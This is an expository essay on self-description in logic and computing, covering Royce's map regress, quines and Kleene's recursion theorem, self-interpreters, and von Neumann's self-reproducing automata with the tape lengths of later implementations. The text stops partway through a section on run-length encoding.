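# Can a System Contain a Compact Description of Itself?

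## What the question asks, and two arguments for the answer no

A self-description is a description of a system that the system contains. A computer can store the circuit diagram of its own processor in memory, and the brain of someone who has studied neuroscience holds some facts about brains, but both descriptions are partial. It is harder to say whether a machine, a program or a mind could hold a description of its own full structure, and whether that description could be much smaller than the thing it describes. Work on the question is spread across logic, computer science, philosophy and physics.

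Many people think the answer is obviously no, and they have two main arguments. One is that a complete self-description would have to include a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on without end. The other is that a system doesn't have enough room to hold a complete description of itself. To check either argument, we first need to define some terms, because "describe" and "itself" can each mean several things.

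### Systems, descriptions and bits

A system is anything with parts that change according to rules. Its state is the condition of those parts at one moment. In a simple traffic light, the rules are that green changes to amber, amber to red, and red to green, and the state is which lamp is on. The state changes every minute or so, always by the same rules.

A description is a string of symbols from which a stated decoder can reconstruct the thing described. The decoder may be a person, a program or a physical process. A knitting pattern, for example, describes a jumper to a knitter but not to most other people. Naming the decoder matters because the same symbols can give different results with different decoders. The string 1000001 decodes to the number sixty-five as a binary numeral, and to the letter A in ASCII, a standard code for text.

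A description's length is usually measured in bits. Claude Shannon (1948) explained the unit in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* using devices with two stable positions, such as relays. One relay stores one bit, and N relays store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states and the base-2 logarithm of 2^N is N. For example, three light switches have eight possible settings, so they store three bits.

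A description is compact when it is much shorter, in bits, than a part-by-part listing of the system. For example, listing a row of 1,000 digits that repeats 01 takes 1,000 bits, one per digit. The instruction "print 01 five hundred times" takes 216 bits, at eight bits for each of its 27 characters. This saving depends on a decoder that can already interpret English, so any claim that a description is short is incomplete unless it specifies what is built into the decoder.

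### Turing machines

The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the standard model of a machine that follows rules in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He started from a person doing sums on squared paper. His machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. The current condition and the scanned symbol together determine whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. The logician Alonzo Church coined the name "Turing machine" in a review of the paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*.

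A complete program can be tiny. Turing's first example starts on a blank tape in condition 1 and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever:

| Condition | What the machine does | Next condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prints 0, moves one square right | 2 |
| 2 | moves one square right | 3 |
| 3 | prints 1, moves one square right | 4 |
| 4 | moves one square right | 1 |

(The squares it skips are for rough notes, which a machine this simple never makes.)

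Turing then coded such tables as strings by writing each line in letters and putting a semicolon after it. He called the string the machine's standard description. Replacing each letter and semicolon with a digit turns it into a number. The first line of the table above becomes 3133253117, and the whole table becomes a number of forty-seven digits.

This code made possible a universal machine, a decoder that can imitate any other machine when given that machine's description. The description sits at the start of the tape, and after it the universal machine keeps a running record of the other machine's tape and condition. At each step it searches the description for the line that fits the latest entry in the record, then writes the next entry as that line directs. Given the description of the four-line machine, it prints 0, 1, 0, 1.

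### Four things a self-description could cover

Someone who asks whether a system can describe itself might mean its program text or its complete momentary state. The program text gives the rules, and for a Turing machine it is the standard description. The state, which Turing called the complete configuration, consists of every symbol on the tape, the position of the scanned square, and the current condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the difference between what a machine should do and what it is doing. The text of the four-line machine is always forty-seven digits long, but once the machine has printed a million figures, its state includes all of them.

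A system's future behaviour is distinct from its text. The four-line machine is easy to predict, but Turing proved that no machine can take an arbitrary standard description and work out whether the machine it describes will go on printing figures for ever, or even whether it will ever print a 0. So a system could have its own complete and correct text and still lack a reliable way to find out what that text will make it do. Different texts can also produce the same behaviour, since adding idle lines to a machine's table doesn't change what the machine does.

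A description can also give general principles of operation, which are often what people want when they ask how something works. "It alternates between two symbols and leaves a gap after each" conveys the principle of the four-line machine without the table. A commenter under *Ask LW*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong about whether a physical system can understand itself, gave the example of a gas. With the gas laws, nobody has to simulate every particle, and the commenter thought most people would say the laws offer more understanding than a complete simulation could.

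An ordinary computer shows how the answer can depend on what is being described. Suppose it has a memory of a billion bits and runs a program a million bits long. The program's text would fit in the memory a thousand times over, and programs called quines, which print exactly their own text, show that a program can produce its text without outside help. A bit-by-bit record of the computer's complete state would take a billion bits, filling the whole memory, including the part needed to run the program. The computer may be able to predict easily what one program will do and have no method for predicting another. The principles it works by fit in a textbook chapter. Two people could therefore disagree about whether this computer "can describe itself" and both be right, if they have different kinds of description in mind.

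### The regress: a map of England in England

The most famous version of the first argument comes from the American philosopher Josiah Royce, in the *Supplementary Essay* to *The World and the Individual* (1899). Royce imagined levelling and smoothing a piece of English ground to draw a perfect map of England on it. A perfect map, for Royce, must include a detail corresponding to every elementary detail of the country, natural or artificial.

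The map is now on the surface of England, so it must show itself. The smaller map inside it must also show a map, and so on without limit. An observer with perfect eyesight who found a last map, with no map inside it, would know that the map-maker had broken the rule.

England is roughly 600 kilometres long. At a scale of one to a thousand, the map is 600 metres long, the map inside it is 60 centimetres long, and the next one is about half a millimetre long. The sixth map would be far smaller than an atom. Royce granted that nobody could physically make such a map, and that the space it occupied would have to be infinitely divisible.

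Much the same regress arises for minds. Royce's example is the thought "To-day is Tuesday". A thinker who was completely aware of having it would also think "this is one of my thoughts", and would then have to be aware of that second thought, and of a third. The post *Ask LW* proposes a physical version in which a brain is given a much larger "co-brain" that consciously perceives everything the first brain does, then a co-co-brain that perceives the co-brain, and so on.

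People usually cite the map to show that complete self-description is impossible, but Royce concluded nearly the opposite. He borrowed the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite system as one whose elements can be matched exactly, one to one, with the elements of only a part of it. For example, if 1 is paired with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on, every whole number gets its own partner among the even numbers, although the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. Royce thought this looks like a contradiction only to someone who expects infinite collections to behave like finite ones. He saw the endless series of maps as the orderly consequence of a single plan.

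He then went much further, arguing that reality as a whole must be a system of this kind, infinite and containing a perfect image of itself, and that "its form is that of a Self". This fitted a view he already held, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce (1855—1916)* traces to an 1885 book. There he proposed that truth and error make sense only if there is an actual infinite mind, an "Absolute Knower", that takes in all truths and all possible errors.

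One can accept the mathematics without the metaphysics. By the same definition, no smaller part of a finite system can match the whole element for element. A finite system can correspond exactly to the whole of itself, as a crystal does after a rotation that leaves its form unchanged, but then the representation is as large as the system. Brains and computers have finitely many parts, at least at any level of detail that anyone proposes to list, so this limit applies to them. The stack of co-brains is also incomplete at any finite height, because nothing observes the newest co-brain. *Ask LW* still counts the endless stack as full self-understanding, on the ground that people understand the natural numbers without having written them all down.

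The regress depends on an unstated premise that a description must be a copy. The map needs a map of itself only because each detail of England needs its own detail on the map. As Royce recognized, an "inexact and summary" map, the kind people actually draw, need not show itself, since one stroke can stand for many facts, much as the word "prime" can stand for all the prime numbers. He set such maps aside because they did not serve the purpose he was interested in. Anyone who uses the regress to argue against self-describing machines or minds must also set aside summary descriptions, and must justify doing so.

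### The size argument

The second argument does not rely on infinity. *Ask LW* attributes it to a religious friend, who held that a physical system cannot understand itself because it would have to do so with resources it already contains. In terms of storage, the claim is that a memory of n bits cannot hold both a record of its own arbitrary n-bit state and anything else.

Suppose a machine has eight bits of memory and uses seven of them to describe its own state, leaving one for everything else. The memory has 256 possible states, but seven bits have only 128 patterns, so at least two states must share a description, and a decoder that reads it cannot tell which of them the machine is in. Leaving more bits for other work makes the problem worse. If the description gets four bits, there are only sixteen patterns, and each describes sixteen states on average. Every state can have its own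 description only if the description takes up all eight bits, but then the description is just the memory itself, and no bits are left for a program to read it.

The count gives the same result for a memory of any size, because fewer than n bits always have fewer than 2^n patterns. A separate memory could hold the record, so the problem arises only when the record must be kept inside the memory it describes.

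In its popular form, the argument is a remark usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be "so simple that we couldn't". The credit is probably right, though the evidence for it is thin. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to the 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, by George Edgin Pugh. He used the lines to open a chapter, credited them to Emerson M. Pugh, and said in a footnote that they came from his father "around 1938". The date therefore depends on a son's statement some four decades later. O'Toole also found two texts from 1980 that credit the biologist Lyall Watson, and was still trying to verify both. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* lists Ian Stewart and Pat Bahn among others who have been credited.

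The father has also been misidentified. The middle initial in the 1977 book fits Emerson Martindale Pugh, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Robert Smith, in *Comments on AI Quotes*, takes him for an engineer who spent decades at IBM working on computer memory, but that was Emerson William Pugh. Emerson Martindale's obituary in Physics Today (1982) names Emerson William as his son and the co-author of his textbook on electricity and magnetism.

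Pugh's line applies the size argument to understanding instead of storage, and the economist Friedrich Hayek later worked out a more careful version of that step. But the simple count assumes that the system has no redundancy, so that all 256 patterns are possible and no part of the memory gives any clue to the rest. That is true of a record of eight fair coin tosses, but far from true of the row of a thousand alternating digits. Whether a program or a brain is more like the tosses or the row depends on its compressibility, which is how far a string can shrink and still let a decoder recover all of it.

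## How a program can hold its own text

The size argument assumes a memory whose contents could be anything. But a programmer chooses a program's text, and can make one part of it describe the rest. A quine is a program written this way that takes no input and prints exactly its own text. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter named such programs after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

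The obvious way to write a quine, putting the program's text inside a print instruction, fails. In Python, `print('hello')` prints the word hello, but not the word print, the brackets or the quotation marks. A second print instruction around that whole line will print the line, but not its own "print" and brackets. The outermost layer is always missing from the output, however many layers the programmer adds, so the programmer stays "off by one", in the words of the online tutorial *Quines*. The regress is the same as in Royce's map, except that each copy needs another copy around it instead of inside it.

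### Using an expression and quoting it

The way out depends on a distinction from logic. People can use an expression to talk about whatever it stands for, or quote it to talk about the expression itself. *Quines* takes three examples from Quine's textbook *Mathematical Logic*:

- Boston is populous.
- Boston is disyllabic.
- "Boston" is disyllabic.

The first sentence is about a city and is true. The second is false, because cities don't have syllables. The third is true, because the quotation marks make it a sentence about a word.

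Quine used quotation to build a sentence that is about itself, although it doesn't contain the words "this sentence":

> "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

The sentence is about the result of taking the phrase *yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation* and putting the same phrase, in quotation marks, in front of it. That result is the sentence itself. The sentence therefore means that it is false, so if it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true.

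The paradox comes from the word "falsehood". The method of self-reference is harmless, as a different phrase shows:

> "Has sixteen words when preceded by its quotation" has sixteen words when preceded by its quotation.

This is true because the phrase has eight words and appears twice. The sentence gives a correct fact about its whole text without containing a copy of that text. It contains a quotation of half the text and a rule for getting the whole from that half.

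### A quine of 31 characters

The same method works in Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The semicolon outside the quotation marks separates two instructions. The first stores the sixteen characters between the quotation marks as a string named `s`. Python doesn't run those characters yet, even though they look like a program.

The second instruction is `print(s%s)`. A percent sign after a string means "fill in the template on the left with the value on the right". Here `s` is both the template and the value. Python copies most of the template's characters straight into the output, but it replaces `%r` with the value in quotation marks and `%%` with a single percent sign.

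| In the template | In the output |
|---|---|
| `s=` | `s=` |
| `%r` | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` |
| `;print(s` | `;print(s` |
| `%%` | `%` |
| `s)` | `s)` |

Read downwards, the right-hand column is the program. It has 2 + 18 + 8 + 1 + 2 = 31 characters, the same ones in the same order. (Python also ends the printed line with a line break, so for a perfect match the program's file needs one too.)

The program uses the stored string in two ways, as a template that determines what Python writes and as data that fills the gap in that template. Python doesn't interpret the data it inserts, so the `%r` inside it stays as two ordinary characters and doesn't open another gap, which stops the regress. John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton uses its stored description in the same two ways.

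There are easier ways to make a program print itself. In BASIC, the one-line program `10 LIST` works because LIST is a built-in instruction to print the current program. An empty file also works on systems that accept it as a program that prints nothing, and one won a prize in a 1994 programming contest. *Quines* treats both as cheating. The objection to LIST is that its result depends on the program it appears in, whereas `1 + 1` is 2 in any program. The Python quine doesn't get its text from anything outside the program.

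### Kleene's recursion theorem

A quine only prints its own text. The American logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, is much more general. It shows that any computable task involving a program's text can be done by a program working on its own text. The proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to build the program. Jones (2013) remarks in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* that Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program, years before anyone built a computer that could run it.

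Let f(x, y) be any computable function, where x is the text of a program and y can be anything. The theorem is that there is a program e such that, for every y, running e on y gives f(e, y).

The proof needs one tool, a function S that inserts an input into a program. If p is a program that takes two inputs, then S(p, x) is the text of a program that has x filled in as the first input and takes only the second. For example, let p be "read x and y; print x + y". Then S(p, 5) is "set x to 5; read y; print x + y". A computer can produce the second text by editing the first. In general, running S(p, x) on y gives the same result as running p on x and y.

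The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Consider the function f(S(x, x), y). It is computable, because f and S are. So some program computes it, and we can call that program m.
2. Let e be S(m, m), which is the program m with its own text inserted as its first input.
3. Run e on any y. Because e is S(m, m), this gives the same result as running m on the inputs m and y. By the choice of m, that result is f(S(m, m), y). But S(m, m) is e, so the result is f(e, y), which is what the theorem requires.

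If the computation of f(e, y) never finishes, neither does the run of e on y, so the two still match.

The expression S(x, x) corresponds to "preceded by its quotation". It takes a text and inserts a quoted copy of that text into it, as `s%s` does in the Python quine. Choosing f(x, y) = x gives a quine, or more precisely a program that prints its own text whatever its input.

### What the theorem allows

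In practice, the theorem means that a programmer can write a program as if someone were going to hand it its own text. The programmer treats the text as an extra input, decides what to do with it, and lets Kleene's construction remove the extra input. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) calls f a "blueprint" for what the program does with its own code. If the blueprint is "count the characters in x", for instance, the finished program can look like this:

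```
s='t="s=%r;exec(s)"%s;print(len(t))';exec(s)
```

`exec(s)` runs the string `s` as a Python program. That program first rebuilds the complete text of the line above and stores it as `t`. Then it prints the length of `t`, which is 44, the actual number of characters in the line. To make the program search its text for a word or count its brackets instead, a programmer would only have to replace `print(len(t))`.

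Jones gives the example of a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. He also uses the theorem to compute factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, in a language with no built-in way for a program to call itself. The blueprint returns 1 if y is 0, and otherwise runs the program x on y − 1 and multiplies the result by y. When x is the program's own text, this computes the factorial of y.

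When Jones and three colleagues tried the factorial program in 1989, computing the factorial of n made an interpreter interpret itself n levels deep, and the running time grew exponentially with n. They solved this by giving the language a symbol whose value is the text of the running program. This adds very little work for the interpreter, which needs that text anyway.

Their symbol is close to BASIC's LIST, so one may ask whether using it is cheating. Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2009), in *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications*, show why such a symbol doesn't change what programs can compute. They prove a version of the theorem about transformations, which says that for any computable way of rewriting programs, some program does the same thing after rewriting as before. They first assume a language with two convenient functions, GetText(), which returns the text of the running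 program, and Execute(), which runs any text it receives. In that language, the program "get my text, rewrite it, and execute the result" does whatever its rewritten version does, as the theorem requires. The assumption is safe because one can translate programs from any ordinary language into this one and back. They conclude that a programmer may write a program "as if its full text is already given to us".

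In this version, the program and its rewritten form behave the same way, but their texts can differ. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) illustrates this by numbering all programs and taking "add one to the number" as the rewriting rule. No number equals itself plus one, but the theorem still guarantees that two neighbouring programs in the list compute the same function. In Kleene's version, by contrast, the program gets its own exact text.

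Durand and colleagues needed this kind of self-reference to construct a set of square tiles with coloured edges that can cover the plane, but only in patterns that never repeat. They made every large block of N by N tiles behave like a single tile from the same set, so that blocks form bigger blocks, and so on without end. The tiles in each block carry out a computation that checks whether the block follows the rules. One rule is that each block must carry the same program as the tiles, so the program has to compare the block with its own text. It can do this because the program's text is written in the tiles, where the computation can read it. The number of tiles in the set grows roughly in proportion to N², but the program works from short rules that describe the tiles rather than from a list of them.

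The theorem also has a version for several programs, each with access to the texts of all the others. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) applies it to a security problem in which two programs must each check what code the other is running. If each program contained the other's complete text as an ordinary quotation, each would have to be longer than the other, which is impossible. The paper turns the proofs of the theorem into working tools that convert source code into programs that avoid this problem.

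The construction does not need a powerful programming language, because the proof uses only the insertion function S. Jones describes how to carry it out in TINY, a language with no loops or conditional tests. Some uses of the theorem, such as the factorial program, also need a universal machine because they have to run the text they receive. The construction can slow a program down, though. In Jones's experiments with a different language, whose programs are strings of two symbols, a small program with access to its own text took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to build the copy before it read its input.

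### How long a quine has to be

The 31-character quine contains its working code twice, once outside the quoted string and once inside it. The working code outside the string is `s=` at the start and `;print(s%s)` at the end. The string repeats both, with a gap marker and one extra percent sign. Any instructions a programmer adds to make the program do something else as well must also appear in both places.

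A language that can run a string as a program doesn't need the second copy. This quine uses `exec`, like the program that counted its own characters:

```
s='print("s=%r;exec(s)"%s)';exec(s)
```

All of the working code is inside the quotation marks, and `exec(s)` runs it from there. The string is therefore both data and code, and the program needs only a fixed amount of text around it. This quine is slightly longer than the first, at 35 characters, but it grows half as fast when the programmer adds instructions. The table below gives the total length for added instructions that contain no percent signs or quotation marks, which would need special treatment.

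| Extra instructions | Template quine | `exec` quine |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31 | 35 |
| 4 characters | 39 | 39 |
| 1,000 characters | 2,031 | 1,035 |

Kleene's own construction follows the first pattern. According to Jones, the finished program contains the code for the task, the code for inserting inputs, and a quoted program that contains both again. He adds that the copies can share storage in memory, so the program may take up considerably less room there than in print.

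The count is especially simple in binary lambda calculus, a language John Tromp introduced in 2004, in which programs are strings of bits. It is based on the lambda calculus, where everything is a function and there are only three kinds of expression: a variable, the definition of a function, and the application of one function to another. Tromp explains in *Binary Lambda Calculus* that 00 marks a definition, 01 marks an application, and one or more ones followed by a zero stand for a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is therefore 0010.

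Tromp's quine starts from a 66-bit program that outputs two copies of its input. When the input is the program's own 66 bits, the output is identical to the complete 132-bit string of program and input. No quotation marks are necessary, because the machine runs the first 66 bits and treats everything after them as data.

In one sense, part of a quine is a compact description of the whole, since the sixteen characters in quotation marks are enough to rebuild all thirty-one. But the other fifteen do the rebuilding and are also part of the program, so the total is still thirty-one. Tromp describes his own quine as "only breaking even". Quines avoid the regress because a finite text can contain everything needed to produce itself, but they don't save any space compared with that text.

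### The objection that a quine leaves out its interpreter

The 31 characters print themselves only when run as Python. The Python interpreter is a far longer program than the quine, and the quine contains none of it. One could reasonably object that a complete self-description should include the interpreter, since it holds most of the instructions needed to print the text.

An interpreter is also a program, so a text can describe it. An interpreter written in the language it interprets is called a self-interpreter. The classic example is the Lisp evaluator that John McCarthy, the language's inventor, wrote in Lisp. A Lisp program is a list, and the evaluator works by checking what kind of list or symbol it has received. If it receives a variable, it looks up the value, and if it receives a quotation, it returns the quoted part untouched. For a conditional, it evaluates the test and then the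 branch that the test selects. For a function call, it evaluates the inputs and then the body of the function. Lynn recalls in *Combinator Golf* that the computer scientist Alan Kay called Lisp the "Maxwell's equations of software", because half a page of code was enough to describe Lisp in itself.

Other self-interpreters are much shorter. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) set out to find very compact interpreters for languages of this type. The current interpreter for binary lambda calculus, written in binary lambda calculus, is 232 bits (29 bytes) long. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022, last updated December 2025) gives the same figure. This interpreter is shorter than the 31-character Python quine, which takes 248 bits at eight bits per character.

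A quine could therefore include the text of its own interpreter and still be short. Even if Tromp's quine had to store all 232 bits of the interpreter in both of its halves, it would grow from 132 bits to 596, plus a few more to join the parts.

These lengths, like those of any description, depend on what is built into the decoder. Lynn gives the extreme case of a language with a built-in symbol, encoded as a single bit, that means "decode the following bits and run them". That bit is a self-interpreter, but nobody could learn from it how the language works. Similarly, the 13-character Python program `exec(input())` reads a line of Python and runs it. McCarthy's evaluator is more informative because it breaks Lisp down into a few simple operations, but a reader must already know what those operations do.

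Writing the interpreter in a different language makes it longer. Tromp's entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, does the same job as the 232-bit (29-byte) self-interpreter in 650 bytes. Justine's version takes 383 bytes, about thirteen times the length of the self-interpreter. It is written in the machine code of a common type of processor, which runs it without another interpreter.

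The objection is right that a quine can't replace its decoder. A quine can contain a description of the decoder, but ultimately a physical device still has to run the quine. Every description, including a knitting pattern, needs a decoder, so this is no special obstacle to self-description.

### The objection that a quine leaves out the machine's state

A quine also doesn't describe the computer running it. While the 31-character program runs, the computer's memory holds the stored string, the output Python is assembling, and a record of which instruction comes next. The processor holds numbers in its registers, which are small internal stores, and its circuits carry voltages. None of this is in the 31 characters. The same text can run on a laptop or a phone, so nobody could work out from the text which voltages are present in either.

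This objection is correct. A programmer could paste the processor's circuit diagram into the quoted string, and the quine would print that too. But the contents of the registers change many millions of times a second, so a text written in advance can't show what they currently are.

Of the four things a self-description could cover, a quine covers all of the program text but none of the momentary state. It covers future behaviour only indirectly, since Turing's proof also applies to programs that have their own text. A program might try to predict its behaviour by simulating its own run, but this raises questions of time and memory that printing a text does not.

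The Python quine also contains no statement of the general principle behind it, which is to fill in a template with its own quotation. A person could memorize all 31 characters without noticing how they work.

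## How a machine can carry a description from which it is rebuilt

A quine produces only text. In September 1948, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could produce another machine like itself. He raised the question in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper he gave as a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena.

He began with a reason to think the answer is no. If one automaton builds another, the builder must in some way contain a complete description of the product, along with machinery to interpret the description and do the building. It therefore seems to have everything the product has and more, so every machine should be simpler than its maker. Machine tools fit this pattern, since they are more complicated than the parts people make with them. But organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods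 of evolution their descendants have become more complicated.

To make the problem precise, von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which many copies of about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float. He gave more detail in lectures in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) after von Neumann's death. The parts include rigid girders, muscles that contract, devices that join or cut, and simple logical switches. Any choice of parts is a compromise, because including a whole organism as a part would leave nothing to explain, while using single atoms would turn the problem into one about chemistry.

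### Constructor, copier and controller

One of the design's three working units is the constructor, A, which builds any automaton X when given an instruction I_X that describes X. It resembles Turing's universal machine, except that it builds the thing described instead of imitating it. The instruction is itself made of parts from the reservoir. In the 1949 version, it is a chain of girders in which a joint with a side piece means 1 and a joint without one means 0.

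A can build things larger than itself, but this alone doesn't solve the puzzle. A larger product needs a longer instruction. Von Neumann thought that on any reasonable view the description of X is "as complex as X itself", so the chain already contained the product's complexity.

The copier, B, duplicates any instruction by copying the chain piece by piece, regardless of what the pieces describe. The controller, C, switches on A and B in the right order, puts the duplicate into the newly built automaton, and releases that automaton.

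Von Neumann called the three units together D. If D holds the instruction for some other machine X, it produces an X with a copy of I_X attached. To get self-reproduction, the designer writes the instruction that describes D, called I_D, and inserts it into D. The result is a new whole, E, which consists of D and I_D. One cycle of reproduction then goes as follows:

| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
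|---|---|---|
| Start | | D holding I_D |
| 1 | A follows I_D and builds a second D | D holding I_D, and a D with no instruction |
| 2 | B copies I_D | the same, and a loose copy of I_D |
| 3 | C inserts the copy into the second D and releases it | two Ds, each holding I_D |

There are now two Es. The order of building and copying doesn't matter much, and in the 1949 version B copies first. None of the three units can reproduce by itself.

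### Why the description doesn't have to describe itself

Von Neumann later redesigned the machine for a cellular automaton, following a suggestion by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. A cellular automaton is a grid of square cells, each in one of a fixed number of states (29 in von Neumann's case). At each time step, every cell follows the same rule, which sets its next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states on the grid, and building one means putting blank cells into the right states. The instruction becomes a row of cells, usually called the tape, beside the machine.

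Suppose a machine fits into a rectangle of a by b cells on the grid. Von Neumann's plan for it lists the state of each cell, plus six numbers for the rectangle's size and position. That makes ab + 6 numbers, with ab + 5 commas between them and a full stop at the end. Even if each number takes up only one cell, the plan needs 2ab + 12 cells. A 10 by 10 machine has 100 cells, and its plan needs at least 212. Enlarging the machine cannot make room for the plan, because the plan grows at least twice as fast.

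I_D avoids this problem by describing D rather than E, so the tape contains no description of itself. The new machine gets its tape from the copier, which has a fixed size but can duplicate a tape of any length.

The design isn't circular, even though C handles I_D and I_D describes C. A, B and C have to work for any X, so the designer can specify them completely before choosing which machine they will build. The designer writes I_D only after that, and attaching it doesn't alter D.

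A interprets the tape and B copies it without interpreting it, which are the same two ways a quine uses its quoted string. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, calls the two techniques exactly the same, but points out that a quine stops once it has printed its text, whereas a new E starts building in its turn.

E also partly answers the objections that a quine leaves out its interpreter and the machine's state. I_D includes a complete plan of A, the unit that interprets it. It leaves out only the rule of the grid, just as a real machine's description would leave out the laws of physics. I_D also gives the state of every cell in D when construction ends, with the cells at rest and waiting for a starting pulse from the parent. With D as the decoder, the tape is therefore enough to rebuild all of E, including the tape, in its initial state. The tape doesn't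 record the cells' later states, while signals are running through the machine.

Von Neumann had the machine copy a description on a tape rather than examine its own body because the tape's cells are at rest. A probe sent into working parts might activate them and change what it was meant to read.

### The threshold of complication

Von Neumann thought the original puzzle did apply to simple machines. He proposed that automata below a certain level of complication can build only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can build their equals or something more complicated.

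He used "complication" to mean how involved an object's operations are, more than how many parts it has. He admitted he could not define this properly. But he thought such a threshold would exist even on the crudest measure, the number of parts, and guessed that with reasonable parts it would be "in the millions".

A machine could build something more complicated than itself if its tape described D together with another automaton F. It would then reproduce and also make an F. A random change in the section of the tape that describes D will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but if the change is in the section on F, the offspring still reproduces, makes a modified F and passes on the modified instruction. F can also become more elaborate without any change to A, which only has to read a longer tape. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the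 first self-reproducing machines, thought later discoveries about evolution tended to confirm this picture, in which the basic biochemical machinery stays the same while the genetic instructions change and grow.

The puzzle starts from a correct assumption, that the builder must contain a complete description and the means of using it. But the builder can give both to the product, so it doesn't follow that the product must have less.

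Von Neumann did not prove where the threshold lies, and his number depends on the choice of parts. Programmers have since built a complete self-reproducing constructor in a cellular automaton from fewer than 13,000 cells, including the tape. This makes his guess of millions look high but doesn't refute it, because grid cells and floating girders are different units.

A machine that can pass on changes does not necessarily evolve. In *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) note that von Neumann's own example has no source of variation, so every copy is identical. Existing implementations are also brittle. In *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Rocha (2025) attributes this to the computer models rather than the general scheme, and argues that redundancy in the code could make the machines more robust.

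### The comparison with DNA

Living cells also use a stored description in two ways. When a cell divides, enzymes called polymerases copy its DNA regardless of what the sequence encodes. To make a protein, ribosomes translate an RNA copy of a gene into a chain of amino acids. The proteins encoded in DNA include polymerases and components of ribosomes, just as I_D includes the plans of B and A.

In a lecture five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene and its copying to the duplication of genetic material. He could have known some of the chemistry, since, as Rocha notes, an experiment by Oswald Avery and two colleagues had identified DNA as the carrier of genetic information in 1944. Von Neumann supplied a logical reason for copying and translation to be separate processes.

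The physicist Erwin Schrödinger missed this separation in 1944, when he described chromosomes as the architect's plan and the builder's craft in one. The biologist Sydney Brenner, whom Rocha quotes, objected that they contain only the plan. Like any other description, DNA needs a decoder, and a parent cell passes on working ribosomes and enzymes along with its DNA, much as E passes on a finished D along with I_D.

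Von Neumann's tape gives the state of every part, but he thought a gene probably contains "only general pointers, general cues". A gene acts inside an existing organism, so a few cues may be enough to select among things the organism can already do. If so, a genome can be much shorter than a part-by-part plan of the body.

### The length of the tape

Von Neumann died in 1957 without finishing the cellular design. In 1955, according to *From Idea to Reality*, John Kemeny had estimated that the machine and its tape would need about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first working version four decades later. They added three states to the original 29 so that signals could cross. This allows much smaller machines, according to the documentation of Golly, a program that runs cellular automata.

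The table gives the size of their machine and several later ones. The body column counts only cells that aren't blank.

| Machine | States per cell | Body (cells) | Tape (cells) | Tape ÷ body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 23.0 |
| Nobili, 2007 | 32 | 5,313 | 56,325 | 10.6 |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 15.9 |
| Buckley, 2008 | 32 | 3,574 | 37,780 | 10.6 |
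| Buckley, 2009 | 32 | 4,855 | 23,577 | 4.9 |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 2.3 |

In every case the tape is longer than the machine it describes. Kemeny's estimate was reasonable, since it falls between the total for the 1995 machine and the total for Buckley's machine with von Neumann's original 29 states. A long tape also takes a long time to process. The 1995 machine needs about 63 billion steps to reproduce, and its designers had not seen it finish reproducing when they published the design. The 2012 machine needs about 180 million steps.

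The 1995 tape is long because of how the machine reads it. Pesavento explains in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that the machine reads the building plan in groups of five bits. Three groups move a writing arm right, up or down, and two others send a starting pulse or change the machine's mode. Any other group sets the state of one cell and moves the arm one place left. To fill a row, the arm first travels along it, using five bits per step, and then returns, using five bits per cell. Each position therefore takes ten bits, even if it stays blank.

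The body fits in a rectangle of 97 by 170, or 16,490 positions, so at ten bits each the plan would take 164,900 bits. The real tape is a little shorter, presumably because the arm doesn't have to reach the end of every row.

The tape is not compact. At 145,315 bits, it is more than two and a half times as long as a plain cell-by-cell listing of the same rectangle. A cell at rest has ten possible states, so recording each cell takes about 3.3 bits, and the whole listing would take roughly 55,000 bits.

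The 2012 machine does better, with a tape some 40 per cent shorter in bits than a listing of its body. The body's rectangle has 7,320 positions, and listing them would take about 24,300 bits. The tape has 8,920 cells, more than the body, but it uses only three kinds of mark, so it can hold at most about 14,100 bits.

### What makes a plan shorter

Much of that improvement came from better coding. In *Self-replication*, on cp4space, Goucher calls the first implementations very inefficient. Goucher worked with Buckley to shorten the tape. One method these machines use is run-length encoding, which replaces a string of identical items with one item and a count. Forty blanks in a row then need one short entry instead of forty.

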